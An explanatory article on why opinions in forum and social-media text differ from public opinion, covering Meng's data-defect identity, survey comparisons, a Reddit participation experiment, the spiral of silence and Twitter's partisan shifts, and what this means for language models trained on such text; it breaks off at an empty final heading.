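# How opinion in online communities differs from public opinion, and what this does to language models

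## Public opinion, self-selected speakers and training text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the public internet, including discussion forums. People on forums argue about abortion, immigration, taxes and, lately, AI itself, so the collection contains opinions as well as facts. Users of such a model might therefore ask whose opinions it learns.

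Pollsters use "public opinion" to mean the share of a whole population that holds each view on a question. Forum text comes only from people who chose to join an online community and write in it. Statisticians call this self-selection, and the views of these people can differ from everyone else's. A model trained on their text does not necessarily take on the same lean, because developers train models in more than one stage.

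Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next piece of text in the collection and its internal numbers are adjusted when the prediction is off. The resulting base model can continue either a conservative editorial or a socialist pamphlet in kind. Post-training then uses example answers and ratings of the model's own answers to turn it into an assistant. The assistant's default stance is the position it takes on a contested question when nobody has told it whose view to give. Forum text goes into the base model, but the example writers, the raters and the company's guidelines all influence the assistant afterwards. A lopsided default stance is therefore not, by itself, evidence that opinion on the forum was lopsided.

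### Probability surveys and opt-in surveys

The usual benchmark for judging whether forum text is skewed is a probability survey, which invites people at random from the whole population, so that each person has a known chance of being invited. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, runs a standing panel of this type. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, it mails a letter and a small incentive to a random sample of addresses from a Postal Service file that covers 90% to 98% of the population, and selects the adult in each household who has the next birthday. In an opt-in survey, by contrast, anyone who clicks on an advertisement or joins a site that rewards people for filling in questionnaires can answer, and nobody knows what chance a given person had of being included.

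In December 2023, a widely covered opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". The following month, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its panel an identically worded question. According to Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. On abortion, 48% of young adults in the opt-in poll said that it should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% on Pew's panel.

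Pew attributes the apparent Holocaust denial among young people in the opt-in poll to "bogus" respondents, who rush through surveys for the reward without regard to the truth and often claim to be young. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of respondents who claimed to be under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put four trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents. About 18% failed at least one, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. None of the three screening methods he tried reliably fixed the problem, and matching people to voter records slightly increased the error because most of the respondents it removed were honest. Pew Research Center also warns, in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, that dishonest respondents can now use AI to fake answers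 at scale.

The Holocaust poll shows how inaccurate results can be when anyone may answer, but it is a poor model of a forum. The main worry about forum text is that the people writing it are sincere but not typical of the public.

The two kinds of survey differ less on more ordinary questions. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares nearly 30,000 interviews from 2021, split between three random panels and three opt-in samples, with 28 official figures on subjects such as work, health and voting. The random panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. But all six samples got some figures nearly right, including the candidates' shares of the 2020 presidential vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*.

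### From a population to a pile of text

At least five filters separate a country's population from the text that a developer trains on. Only some people use the platform. Many of those who do are lurkers, who read without posting and so leave no trace of what they think. Those who post write very different amounts, and someone who posts a thousand comments supplies about a thousand times as much training text as someone who posts one. Moderators then delete some posts, and on many sites readers' votes make others harder to see. Finally, the developer chooses what to keep for the training set, using rules about quality or popularity that can favour some opinions even if the rules have nothing to do with opinion.

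Several weak filters can together have a large effect. Suppose an opinion splits a population evenly, and its holders (or their words) are 1.2 times as likely as the rest to get through each of the five filters. The odds multiply to 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.5, so roughly 71% of the text left after all five filters comes from people who hold the opinion. If two of the filters lean the other way by the same factor, the share is only about 55%. These numbers are invented, and on a real platform the filters might nearly cancel out. Researchers cannot tell from the surviving text alone whether they do, because it contains only what got through.

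### Meng's identity

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, worked out how much such filtering distorts an average. Take a population and a yes-or-no opinion, coded 1 for people who hold it and 0 for the rest. A share f of the population takes part, in a poll or on a forum, and one uses the participants' average to estimate everybody's. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that

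error of the sample mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and holding the opinion. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population. It is 0.5 when the population is evenly split and gets smaller as the split becomes more uneven.

The derivation is short. The participants' average differs from the population's by the covariance between taking part and holding the opinion, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, in this case σ for the opinion and √(f(1 − f)) for taking part. Dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f leaves √((1 − f)/f). Because this is only algebra, it holds for any dataset, however people came to be in it, as long as they answer truthfully. (The bogus respondents in the Holocaust poll break that condition.)

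Suppose an opinion splits a country 50/50, 1% of the population writes on a forum, and each writer posts once. Let ρ be 0.02, a correlation most researchers would treat as zero. The square root of 0.99/0.01 is about 9.95, so the error is 0.02 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 10 percentage points, and about 60% of the forum's posts are in favour. This is the result when 1.2% of the people who hold the opinion write on the forum, compared with 0.8% of those who do not.

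How large a random sample would do as well? The expected squared error of a random sample of n people is close to σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of the forum's error gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

With the numbers above, this is 0.01/(0.99 × 0.0004), or about 25 people. The formula does not include the size of the population. A forum with 2.6 million writers in a country of 260 million and one with 260,000 writers in a country of 26 million are both about as accurate as a random sample of 25 people. Yet the textbook margin of error for 2.6 million answers is ±0.06 percentage points, even though the estimate is off by 10 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

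Growth alone does not correct this bias. If the forum becomes ten times as popular with the same imbalance, so that 12% of holders and 8% of the others write on it, 60% of its writers still hold the opinion. More participants improve the estimate only if the newcomers are less lopsided than the people already there.

Meng applied his analysis to the 2016 US presidential election. He used a large election survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in the survey and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

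Forum text doesn't fit this set-up because some people post more than once. Meng also gives a version of the identity for weighted averages, in which some people's answers count more than others'. Survey researchers choose these weights to correct a skew. On a forum, each person's weight is the amount they write, and if people with a particular opinion write more, the weights add to the skew.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies Meng's argument to machine learning, where more training data cannot make up for biased selection. The analogy is limited because Meng's identity concerns an average, and a base model does not compute the average opinion in its training text but learns which opinions tend to go with which contexts. Skewed training text makes a skewed default stance plausible, but the identity does not give the size of that skew, and post-training could reverse its direction.

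### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Researchers can rarely measure ρ, because doing so requires an independent record of the truth. For COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had such a record, because it collected counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official share of adults who had received at least one dose.

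| Survey | Answers | Whom it invited | Share of invitees who took part | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | random draw of active Facebook users | 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | random draw of households with a mobile number or email address on file | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | members of a panel with random recruitment by post | 50% | 4.2 points |

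Both very large surveys overestimated uptake, with tiny margins of error. In April 2021 the effective sample size of the Facebook survey was below 10. The small panel's margins of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Both large surveys invited people at random, so neither was opt-in, but the lists they drew from had gaps (the Census Bureau had contact details for about 81% of the households in its address file), and the great majority of the people they invited did not answer.

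Weighting did not correct these errors. Weighting a survey means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. The Facebook survey was weighted by age and gender but not by education, and people with a high-school education or less made up 21% of its weighted sample, against 39% of American adults. Those people were also less likely to have had the vaccine, which explains part of the error. But the Household Pulse was weighted by education and race and was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues also took one March wave of the small panel and weighted it only by age and gender, as the Facebook survey had been. It then overestimated uptake by 2 points, while the Facebook survey overestimated it by 11. Most of the difference therefore came from who was in each sample before weighting.

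Small surveys are not necessarily accurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the team checked also missed the official figure. But in India, too, a larger survey did worse than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the international edition of the Facebook survey, with about 25,000 answers, overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 percentage points on average, while a designed survey with about 2,700 answers overestimated it by 14.

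In their reply, *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, accept that it overestimated vaccination. They object that it was meant to detect changes and compare places, while Meng's identity applies only to the estimate of a single average. By early May the survey's ranking of the states agreed well with the official one (a rank correlation of 0.8). Even in late March, when the states barely differed and the ranking was least accurate, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match it. They add that ρ, when calculated from the total error, reflects false or mistaken answers as well as who took part. Bradley and colleagues point out that both large surveys also exaggerated how fast uptake rose.

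The operators' main point also applies to forums. A skewed forum may correctly show that an opinion is becoming more common, or that one community is more hostile to it than another, if the skew stays about the same over time and between communities. But it will not show what share of the public holds the opinion, and the operators concede the error on that question in their reply.

### The objection that surveys are self-selected too

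Surveys are also voluntary, and most people don't answer them. In the June 2026 wave of Pew's panel, 86% of the members whom Pew asked completed the questionnaire. But only 12% of the people Pew had originally approached answered its recruitment survey, 74% of those agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying these four figures gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. A sceptic could therefore ask why we should trust these few respondents over the millions of people who write on a forum.

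One reason is that the relevant f in Meng's formula is the share of the randomly drawn group who responded, which was 3% for Pew's survey. Its 3,488 respondents were only about 0.001% of American adults, but the random draw had already reduced the population to a much smaller group that resembled it, and self-selection happened only within that group. With ρ at 0.02 and an evenly split opinion, the error is 5.7 points before any weighting, which is smaller than the forum's 10 but not negligible. If half of the invited people answer, as in the Axios-Ipsos survey, the error falls to 1 point, but that calculation leaves out everyone who declined to join the panel.

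The correlation is probably also smaller. People accept or decline a place on a general panel before they know what most of its surveys will ask, whereas people join a gun forum because they care about guns. Panels like Pew's recruit at random, so nobody can volunteer for them, and this makes them, in Mercer's words, "generally immune" to bogus respondents.

Weighting corrects some of the remaining error. Pew adjusts its panel for age, education, race, region, religion, party, internet use, volunteering and vote in the 2024 election, among other things. This corrects errors associated with those traits, but not differences between people who answer and people who don't when both have the same age, education, party and so on. Researchers who study an anonymous forum seldom know even the age or education of the people writing, so they usually have nothing to weight by.

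Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, gives an example of how matching on traits can fail. The 2024 Cooperative Election Study selected 60,000 people from YouGov's pool to match American adults on characteristics such as gender and race, but Trump's voters were still under-represented. For estimating his vote, the effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state, although Texas alone had more than 4,000 respondents. Those figures include respondents who did not go on to vote, which probably overstates the problem. Correcting for turnout reduced the correlation between responding and voting for Trump by about a third. Weunits based on the election result itself brought the error for Trump down to the level of the error for his opponent, Kamala Harris, but pollsters don't have that result before election day.

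Random sampling doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared German surveys on COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. For adults under 60, the median error across 34 surveys, some with random samples and some without, was 9.8 percentage points. Every random-sample survey conducted only online or only by telephone overestimated the vaccination rate. Random-sample surveys that combined two ways of answering were more accurate, with a typical error of 4 points. Weighting the responses generally improved accuracy.

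The case for probability surveys depends a good deal on outside benchmarks. Results from three random panels, one of them Pew's, differed from official figures by an average of 2.6 points. All three panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because politically and civically engaged people are more likely to be on them. Benchmarks exist for things like votes, jobs and vaccinations, but not for opinions about abortion or AI. Researchers therefore have to assume that a method that comes within a few points on facts does about as well on attitudes. This assumption is less safe for attitudes linked to civic engagement, but most researchers accept it because they have nothing better. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), for example, uses only probability surveys to compare polls about AI.

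By this standard, a gap of two or three points between a forum and a probability survey means little, but a gap of 20 points needs explaining. The posts alone cannot explain it because, as Meng points out, researchers cannot estimate ρ from data in which everyone took part. To learn how people who write differ from people who stay silent, they need data from both groups.

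## Who speaks and who stays silent: a field experiment on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site made up of thousands of communities called subreddits. Volunteers moderate each one, and members reply to one another in threads and vote comments up or down. As on other forums, a small number of members write much of the text. The 90-9-1 rule of thumb, from 2006, holds that 90% of an online community's members only read, 9% contribute now and then, and 1% write most of the content. Van Mierlo (2014) noted in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* that marketers widely accepted the rule although hardly anyone had tested it.

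Posting is very unequal, though the proportions vary by site. The top 1% of commenters are less dominant than the rule suggests. Vuorio and Horne's *A lurking bias* (2023) analysed 49 million Reddit comments that 2.5 million accounts posted in January 2015. The most active 1% wrote 25% of them, and the most active 10% wrote 68%. Kim and Noh's *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) studied 260 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator. The top 10% of commenters wrote about half, and commenting was most unequal on political stories. Both studies leave out people who never comment, so neither tests the rule's figure of 90%. *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users* found that 60–70% of registered users on two British forums about respiratory illness had never posted.

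None of these counts measures what the silent members think. To find out, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen created their own subreddits and surveyed all the members before any of them could post (*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, 2025).

### The experiment

The team advertised on Reddit for people in the United States to take part in political discussions. Of the 788 who completed a first survey about their background, political views and online habits, the team admitted 520 whose accounts and answers passed its checks. It assigned them at random to six private subreddits of about 87 people each. From 10 June to 5 July 2024, the team posted statements on 20 political issues in every subreddit, five a week. Half of the statements leaned left and half right. Members answered a short survey each week about their subreddit and its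 discussions, and at the end they answered most of the first survey's questions again.

In two communities, members could earn $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. In another two, the researchers reminded members to stay civil, respectful and on topic, and turned on Reddit's automatic moderation filters. The remaining two served as controls.

Of the 520 members, 331 (64%) wrote at least one comment. They wrote 5,819 comments, an average of about 18 each. The standard deviation was 19, larger than the average, and the most prolific member wrote 114, so many people wrote a handful of comments and a few wrote dozens. With the members' consent, the team also collected 62,981 comments that members wrote elsewhere on Reddit over 12 weeks, to compare their behaviour in the experiment with their usual behaviour.

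The share who never posted, 36%, is far below the 90% in the rule of thumb. But these people had signed up for a discussion study, and a third of the communities paid their members to comment. Some of the 189 silent members also ignored every weekly survey. The team assumed they had stopped paying attention to the study, and did not count them as lurkers when it compared lurkers with people who posted.

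### Who posted, and how they saw the discussion

The analysis separates whether a person writes anything from how much they write once they start.

No demographic trait significantly predicted who would lurk. But lurkers were more likely than posters to see the group as toxic and polarised, and less likely to see it as respectful and knowledgeable. They also found the discussions less enjoyable and less constructive.

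Among members who posted, the heaviest posters were more often men, were more interested in politics, and had said in the first survey that they often comment online. Like the lurkers, they tended to see the group as toxic, polarised and lacking in knowledge. Oswald and colleagues suggest that hostility keeps out people who are sensitive to it, leaving those who mind it less or are even spurred on by it.

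The researchers tried to separate how toxic a group was from how toxic its members thought it was. They used Google's Perspective tool to score comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. A community's average score correlated at only 0.15 with its members' impressions, and those impressions still predicted posting after the researchers adjusted for the score. The average scores also predicted posting, but there were only six to compare, one for each community.

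The impressions may not have caused the behaviour. Members reported them during the discussions. Someone who writes 100 comments will probably get into more arguments than someone who writes two, and may call the group toxic for that reason. Random assignment doesn't settle this, because the researchers randomised the payments and reminders, not people's impressions.

### What the payments and reminders changed

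Paying people made participation more equal. The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone writes the same number of comments and approaches 1 if one person writes them all. The coefficient was significantly lower in the communities with payments than in the controls, but still high. "There was some change, but not a huge one," Oswald says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*.

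The reminders did not make participation more equal, and neither intervention reduced toxicity, which was already low (the average comment scored 0.11). An earlier version of the paper, *A Collective Field Experiment Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions*, reported that the reminders "unexpectedly increased toxicity", and a news item from a co-author's research group, SynoSys' *New Paper* (2025), repeats this. The published paper reports no effect of the reminders. But with only two communities in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

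Members whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes tended to write more the next day. If people upvote opinions they share, votes could encourage the majority in a community to write more, but the team did not test that.

### Did the silent members hold different opinions?

Oswald and colleagues surveyed all participants, so they could compare lurkers with posters. The two groups differed in activity, political interest and how they saw the discussion. The researchers did not show that the groups held different opinions on the 20 issues, and they found no notable difference in how the groups' political views changed over the four weeks. Most participants were liberal and agreed on many issues, so there was little room for opinions to differ.

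By Meng's identity, unequal participation biases an estimate only if it is correlated with the opinion being estimated. The experiment gives one hint of such a correlation. Among members who posted, those who thought their views were further from the group's wrote more comments. In a mostly liberal group, this could make the comments less liberal than the membership.

Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, found some evidence that people who comment can hold different views from the wider audience. They advertised posts about racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users. People in conservative areas commented more often than people in progressive areas but were less likely to click a reaction such as "like", and the comments were overwhelmingly negative. Someone who read only the comments would therefore hear disproportionately from places where the message was unpopular.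 But the study compared areas, so it cannot show whether commenters disagreed with their silent neighbours.

Heavy and light commenters can also differ in tone, though not always in the same direction. Kim and Noh found that frequent commenters on Naver News were more likely to be hostile. Vuorio and Horne studied Reddit comments mentioning Islam, Muslims or Arabs around the time of the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, and found that the most active users were slightly less negative than the least active. Vuorio and Horne counted positive and negative words, which measures tone crudely and does not measure opinion.

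### The spiral of silence

People's opinions could affect how much they post if they keep unpopular views to themselves. In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who believe they are in the minority stay quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence would make their view look rarer than it is and discourage others who hold it from speaking up, a process she called the spiral of silence.

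In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) looked for this effect in political subreddits. They had the language model GPT-4 propose controversial topics with two opposing views on each, because existing posts would leave out whatever people were afraid to say. They asked members whether the topics suited the community, then surveyed active members recruited through the paid research site Prolific about 11 topics, including abortion, voter ID laws and military spending.

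For each topic, participants chose the view they agreed with and rated how far they thought most of the subreddit agreed with it. They then imagined a relevant post on which nobody had yet expressed that view, and rated how likely they would be to express it from their main account. The researchers removed views that a participant thought the subreddit should not allow. The final analysis covers 439 responses from 58 people in 12 subreddits.

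Participants stayed silent 72.1% of the time when they believed that most members did not share their view, and about half the time when they believed that most did. Silence here means that they did not rate themselves as likely to post the view. The spiral of silence could therefore account for the extra 20 to 25 percentage points, and the rest is ordinary reluctance to post. Participants were also less likely to upvote a view they thought was unpopular (65%, compared with 83% for views they thought were popular), even though votes on Reddit are anonymous.

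An earlier version of the study, with 627 responses, reported that people were more willing to voice minority views in communities they considered inclusive. In the final version, which has stricter rules about which responses to keep, the relationship points the same way but is not statistically significant. People were significantly more willing to voice minority views in communities they considered diverse. They were less willing in communities whose moderators removed more posts, although the researchers had expected moderation to make people feel safer. These are correlations across only 12 subreddits, and heavy moderation might cause the silence or be a sign of an intolerant community.

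In the Reddit experiment, posters who felt further from their group wrote more, which seems to conflict with the main result of the survey by Zhao and colleagues. Both could be true if most people who feel outnumbered say nothing while a few argue at length. The two studies also measured different things, since the experiment recorded what people wrote and the survey asked what they would do.

People who stay silent in one subreddit may still speak in another. Of the 58 participants, 54 were active in more than one community. Opposition to abortion was a minority view in r/politics, a large subreddit for US political news, but the majority view in r/conservative, so someone who kept quiet in one could speak freely in the other. A developer who trains a model on text from the whole site would collect both discussions, and the balance between them would depend on how much people write in each.

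### From members to comments

A hypothetical forum with 100 members shows how silence and heavy posting combine. In it, 40 members support a policy and 60 oppose it. Five supporters write 50 comments each, and the other 35 write one each. Twelve opponents write five comments each, and the other 48 write nothing.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Supporters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 | 40% |
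| Members who post | 40 | 12 | 77% |
| Comments | 285 | 60 | 83% |

If the comments are equally long, supporters write 83% of the text that a model would read, although they are only 40% of the members. Most of this distortion comes from the silence of the 48 opponents. Counting each poster once, however much they write, would only reduce the supporters' share to 77%. Limiting everyone to five comments would reduce it to 50%, because each group would then have 60 comments.

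Now suppose that posting habits have nothing to do with opinion. Two of the 40 supporters and three of the 60 opponents write 50 comments each, and everybody else writes one. Five people again write most of the 345 comments, but supporters write 138 of them, or 40%, which matches their share of the group. The fact that a few people wrote most of a forum's text therefore doesn't show whether its opinions are skewed, or in which direction.

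### Limits of the two studies

The participants in the Reddit experiment were volunteers, mostly liberal and well educated, with an average age of 43. They received gift vouchers for taking part, whether or not they commented. They knew that researchers were watching, and they wrote longer and less toxic comments than they usually did on Reddit. The number of comments they wrote was only weakly correlated (0.14) with their "karma", Reddit's score of how well other users have received a person's comments.

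A private group of 87 people may also work differently from a public forum. The subreddits that Zhao and colleagues offered their participants each had more than 100,000 members. Both studies recruited only people in the United States and covered only politics, so their results may not hold in other countries or for other subjects. Both included people who seldom or never post, but only those who agreed to answer a researcher's questions.

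## Twitter compared with national surveys

Researchers have compared Twitter with surveys more often than any other platform. Most of its users' short messages, called tweets, are public, which makes them easier to collect than Facebook posts, as the Norwegian university NTNU notes in *Why Social Media Data Don’t Tell Us Very Much About Public Opinion*. Most of the comparisons date from before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. He later renamed the platform X.

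### Reactions to the same events

*Twitter Reaction to Events Often at Odds with Overall Public Opinion* (Mitchell and Hitlin, 2013) compared tweets about eight American political events with Pew Research Center polls on the same events. Software estimated what share of the assertions in the tweets was positive and what share was negative.

The tweets roughly matched the polls on two of the events and differed on the other six. The tweets were more liberal than the public after a court ruling for same-sex marriage, the first presidential debate of 2012 and Barack Obama's re-election. They were less favourable to Obama than the public was after his 2012 State of the Union speech and his second inaugural address. The table gives the four events with the clearest figures. The last column is Twitter's net reaction (positive minus negative) minus the public's.

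| Event | Tweets, positive / negative | Poll, positive / negative | Difference in net reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling for same-sex marriage | 46% / 8% | 33% / 44% | +49 points |
| Obama's re-election | 77% / 23% | 52% / 45% | +47 points |
| State of the Union speech, 2012 | 21% / 40% | 42% / 27% | −34 points |
| Supreme Court upholds Obama's health law | about half / half | 36% / 40% | about +4 points |

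Twitter's users leaned Democratic. Of the adults who posted news there, 57% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 46% of the public. That lean could help explain the first two rows, but it would push the third row in the opposite direction from the one observed. Mitchell and Hitlin think that different people speak up about different events. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, because they did not identify who tweeted about each event.

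Part of the gap may also come from how opinion was measured. Tweets about both presidential candidates were mostly negative throughout the autumn of 2012, so a speech could get a poor reception on Twitter simply because people go there to complain. Some of the tweets were also by teenagers and people outside the United States, whom the polls left out.

### Who used Twitter, and who wrote the tweets

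Wojcik and Hughes (2019), in *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, surveyed 2,791 American adults who used Twitter, drawn from a randomly recruited panel. The respondents had agreed to share their account names, so the researchers could compare each person's opinions with the number of tweets that person wrote.

At the time, 22% of American adults used Twitter. Their median age was 40, compared with 47 for all adults, and 42% had a university degree, compared with 31%. Half of users tweeted no more than about twice a month. The most active tenth wrote 80% of all the tweets, and the median member of that tenth wrote 138 a month.

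These figures let us estimate how much of the skew comes from who joined Twitter and how much from who tweeted a lot. The last column of the next table weights the most active tenth of users at 80% and everyone else at 20%. This assumes that within each group, people with different opinions tweet equally often.

| | All US adults | Twitter users | Most active tenth | Users counted by tweets written |
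|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat or leans Democratic | 52% | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Black people are treated less fairly than white people | 54% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Immigrants strengthen the country | 57% | 66% | 70% | 69% |
| Women still face obstacles that men do not | 56% | 62% | 69% | 68% |

On party and on the treatment of Black Americans, the heavy tweeters were almost identical to everyone else on the platform, so it made no difference that they wrote most of the text. On immigration, joining accounts for 9 points of the skew and unequal posting for about 3. On obstacles to women, each accounts for about 6. (The most active tenth were also 65% women, compared with 48% of the rest.)

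The calculation, though, describes the people who tweet rather than what their tweets express. Most users seldom tweet about politics. In the previous 30 days, 42% of the most active tenth had done so, compared with 13% of the others. The opinions in political tweets could therefore be more or less skewed than the table suggests.

### Does the lean disappear after adjusting for age and education?

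If Twitter leans left only because its users are young and educated, a researcher who knows their ages and education can correct for it. Mellon and Prosser (2017) used a British probability survey to test whether demographics explain the political differences between social media users and non-users. Users of Twitter and Facebook were younger and better educated than non-users, held more liberal views, and were more likely to support Labour if they voted. But Mellon and Prosser found no statistically significant differences in political attention, values or behaviour between users and non-users of the same age, gender and education.

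This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reweight social media data, but small differences may remain, because a survey can easily miss a gap of a few points. The raw gap also changed between elections. According to Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible*, British Twitter users voted Labour over Conservative by 37% to 31% in 2015, while people who did not use Twitter voted Conservative over Labour by 38% to 31%. Twitter's lean to the left had grown substantially by the 2017 election.

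In the United States, age alone did not explain why Twitter users leaned more Democratic than the public. Wojcik and Hughes found that 63% of Twitter users under 50 were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 55% of all adults under 50. Among people aged 50 and over, the figures were 53% and 47%. These gaps of 8 and 6 points were about as large as the overall gap of 8 points. Splitting people into two broad age groups adjusts only crudely for age, and adjusting for education as well might have reduced the gap further.

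Both studies also compare people who use a platform with people who don't, but neither compares users who tweet about a subject with users who have the same traits and say nothing about it.

### Joining a platform and joining a discussion

Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023), in *Quantifying participation biases on social media*, distinguish selection bias from participation bias. Selection bias is the difference between the population and a platform's users, and participation bias is the difference between those users and the ones who discuss a particular topic.

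Researchers estimated participation bias for tweets about gun control without identifying individual users, by using the opinions in the tweets to infer which groups had written them. In a national poll, 86% of Democratic men and 92% of Democratic women said that controlling gun violence was more important than protecting gun rights, as did 20% of Republican men and 26% of Republican women. Suppose that people on Twitter hold the same views as people of the same party and sex in the poll. If the four groups tweet about guns in equal numbers, 56% of those tweeting will favour control. If only 46% favour it, Republicans must make up about 65% of them, assuming equal numbers of men and women.

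The model combines eight survey questions and allows for errors in the polls and in the classification of tweets. The team trained a classifier on tweets with hashtags typical of each side, then used it to sort about 3 million tweets into those for and against gun control. The model estimated that 59% of the people tweeting about gun control were Republicans and 41% were Democrats. Pew's figures for Twitter users as a whole were 60% leaning Democratic and 35% leaning Republican, so participation bias had more than cancelled out selection bias.

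The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people who tweet about guns think like other people of their party and sex. If Democrats who oppose gun control are especially keen to tweet about it, the model will count them as Republicans. The model did well when the team tested it on simulated platforms, but the simulation was built on the same assumption, so it could not reveal this error. A Pew poll gives the estimate some outside support, since Republicans were 3.4 times as likely as Democrats to say they at least sometimes visited websites about guns. Pokhriyal and colleagues say the finding needs more validation.

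### Predicting elections from tweets

Some early results suggested that tweets might replace polls. In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor and colleagues (2010) counted positive and negative words in tweets from 2008 and 2009. The balance between the two in tweets about jobs rose and fell with surveys of consumer confidence, and the balance in tweets about Obama followed his approval rating as president. The best correlations were around 0.7 to 0.8. But the balance did not follow the polls during the 2008 election campaign. The number of tweets mentioning Obama rose as his support rose, but so did the number mentioning his opponent, John McCain.

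Twitter data, like the Facebook vaccine survey, can track rises and falls without getting the level right, and an election forecast needs an accurate level.

In 2012 the computer scientist Daniel Gayo-Avello reviewed attempts to forecast elections from tweets, in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter and All I Got Was This Lousy Paper*. He found that researchers had almost always made their predictions after the election, when they could choose the method that worked. Some counted every mention of a party as a vote, and others counted only positive mentions. They often compared their accuracy with a coin toss, although predicting that the incumbent will win is much more accurate. The software that judged tone was only slightly better than chance on political tweets, which are often sarcastic, and researchers took propaganda and rumours at face value. Most also ignored the age and other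 traits of the people tweeting, and the fact that these people had chosen to tweet about politics.

Tweets may still predict some outcomes when the people who determine those outcomes use Twitter. In an interview published by the Oxford Internet Institute, a researcher points out that tweets are unlikely to predict sales of products that mostly poorer or older people buy. The same reasoning applies to predicting the vote for a party with many older voters.

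Polls that users ran on Twitter leaned strongly towards Donald Trump, according to PsyPost's *Twitter polls exhibit large pro-Trump bias*. This skew differed from that of the user base.

### How the platforms have changed

Twitter's user base has shifted toward Republicans since Musk bought the company. Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2025) reports that 34% of Democrats, 28% of independents and 20% of Republicans used Twitter in early 2023. Edison's 2024 survey found a significant fall in use, entirely among Democrats and independents. By 2025 most of the platform's users were Republicans, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Some social media platforms become more polarized, reflecting a hyper-partisan America*, which draws on Pew's surveys.

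*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (2025) found that the party balance of posting on Twitter moved by nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats to Republicans, and a later version raised the figure to more than 70. Most other platforms also moved towards Republicans but still leaned Democratic overall. On all the platforms, the most partisan users posted the most about politics.

Tweets from 2018 and tweets from 2025 are therefore likely to lean in opposite directions on many partisan questions, even if nobody in the country has changed their mind. A correction for the bias in the 2018 tweets would make the bias in the 2025 tweets worse.

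X is also smaller than its prominence in research suggests. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) gives the share of US adults who say they ever use each platform:

| Platform | Share of US adults, 2025 |
|---|---|
| YouTube | 84% |
| Facebook | 71% |
| Instagram | 50% |
| TikTok | 37% |
| WhatsApp | 32% |
| Reddit | 26% |
| Snapchat | 25% |
| X | 21% |
| Threads | 8% |
| Bluesky | 4% |
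| Truth Social | 3% |

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) found that YouTube and Facebook were still the most widely used platforms. In Pew's 2025 survey, men were more likely than women to use X (25% against 16%) and Reddit (29% against 23%), according to the trade magazine JCK. Only 15% of people with a high-school education or less used Reddit.

People can use a platform without posting publicly on it. Shearer (2026) reports in *How Do Americans Engage With News Online?* that most Americans chat privately about news online, but only about a quarter post about it publicly. Private conversations also express opinions, but public collections of text don't include them.

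### A less partisan subject: self-driving cars

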